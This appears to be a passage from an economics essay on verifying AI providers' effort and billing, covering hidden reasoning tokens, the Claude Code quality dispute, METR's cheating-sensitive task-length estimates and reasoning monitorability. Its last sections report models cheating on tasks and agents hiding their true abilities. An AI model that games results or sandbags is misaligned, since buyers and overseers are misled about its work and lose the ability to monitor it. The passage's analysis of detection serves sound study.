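Billing for hidden reasoning is even harder to check, because the customer pays for tokens it never sees. *CoIn* (2025), by Guoheng Sun and colleagues, proposes that the provider commit to coded fingerprints of the hidden tokens. An auditor can then sample them to check the count and whether the reasoning relates to the question. In their tests, the method detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. The method depends on the provider's cooperation, and a provider that padded its reasoning with relevant but unnecessary steps would probably pass.

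### The dispute over Claude Code

In spring 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that it had become worse at difficult work. Fortune (2026) reported that their anger threatened the goodwill Anthropic had built among developers. Boris Cherny, the product's creator, blamed a change that let the model set how long it thinks and a lower default effort level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret these changes as raising profit at users' expense.

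Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* keeps the second of these explanations, leaves out the first, and adds two more.

| Change | In effect | Stated purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits, which had been long enough to make the screen seem frozen | Users found the system less intelligent |
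| Old reasoning cleared from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster resumption at lower cost | A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the system became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers | Scores on one evaluation fell by 3% |

The first change most resembles a cut in effort. Anthropic explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) that the effort setting affects thinking time, how many files the system reads, how many tools it uses, and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. Anthropic had found in its own tests that the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster at medium effort on most tasks.

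The economists' reading has some support. Lower effort uses less computing, which saves the provider money when a customer pays a flat subscription. The changes affected Claude Code and related products but not the direct service for developers, where customers usually pay by the token. A simpler explanation for that pattern, though, is that Anthropic made the changes in the products' own software and settings.

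Other details don't fit well with a profit motive. Anthropic announced the lower default inside the product, let users change it back, and restored the higher default after users complained. The bug in the second change stopped the system from reusing stored text, which probably increased the computing needed, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits early. Anthropic denies ever degrading its models intentionally, but outsiders can't verify this. Lowering the default would both save money and shorten waits, so outsiders can't tell from the change alone which mattered more to Anthropic.

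This was not hidden effort in the strict sense, because Anthropic had announced the new default. But most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic added notices about the setting, so in practice the provider chose the level of effort for them.

The slow diagnosis may be the more important lesson. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its staff's use nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. The bug had passed human and automated reviews, and finding its cause took more than a week.

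A customer has much less evidence. If 75% of its tasks normally succeed, it would need results from about 1,700 tasks before a change and 1,700 after it for a drop of three percentage points to be twice its standard error. Many users comparing their experiences can notice a decline sooner than any one of them, and in this case their complaints did change the provider's behaviour, although restoring the default took 34 days.

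### Cheating and reasoning that is hard to monitor

Paying by result avoids the need to observe effort, but only if the buyer can tell a real result from a fake one. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem in June 2026 when it estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counts cheating as success.

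The two figures differ by a factor of about 24, and METR considers neither robust. A buyer who could not recognise the cheating would pay for the longer tasks as though the model had done them. A larger payment for success would make cheating more attractive unless the buyer also got better at detecting it. Sales targets had a similar effect at Wells Fargo, where branch employees under pressure to meet them opened accounts without customers' permission.

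AI agents have also been known to hide their true abilities to avoid serving a user's goal, as Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note.

One way to catch such behaviour is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which means that a reader can learn less about what the model is doing from its written reasoning. The reasoning may still be worth reading, but an operator would have to rely more on other evidence, such as a record of the files the agent opened, or a rerun of the task without it.
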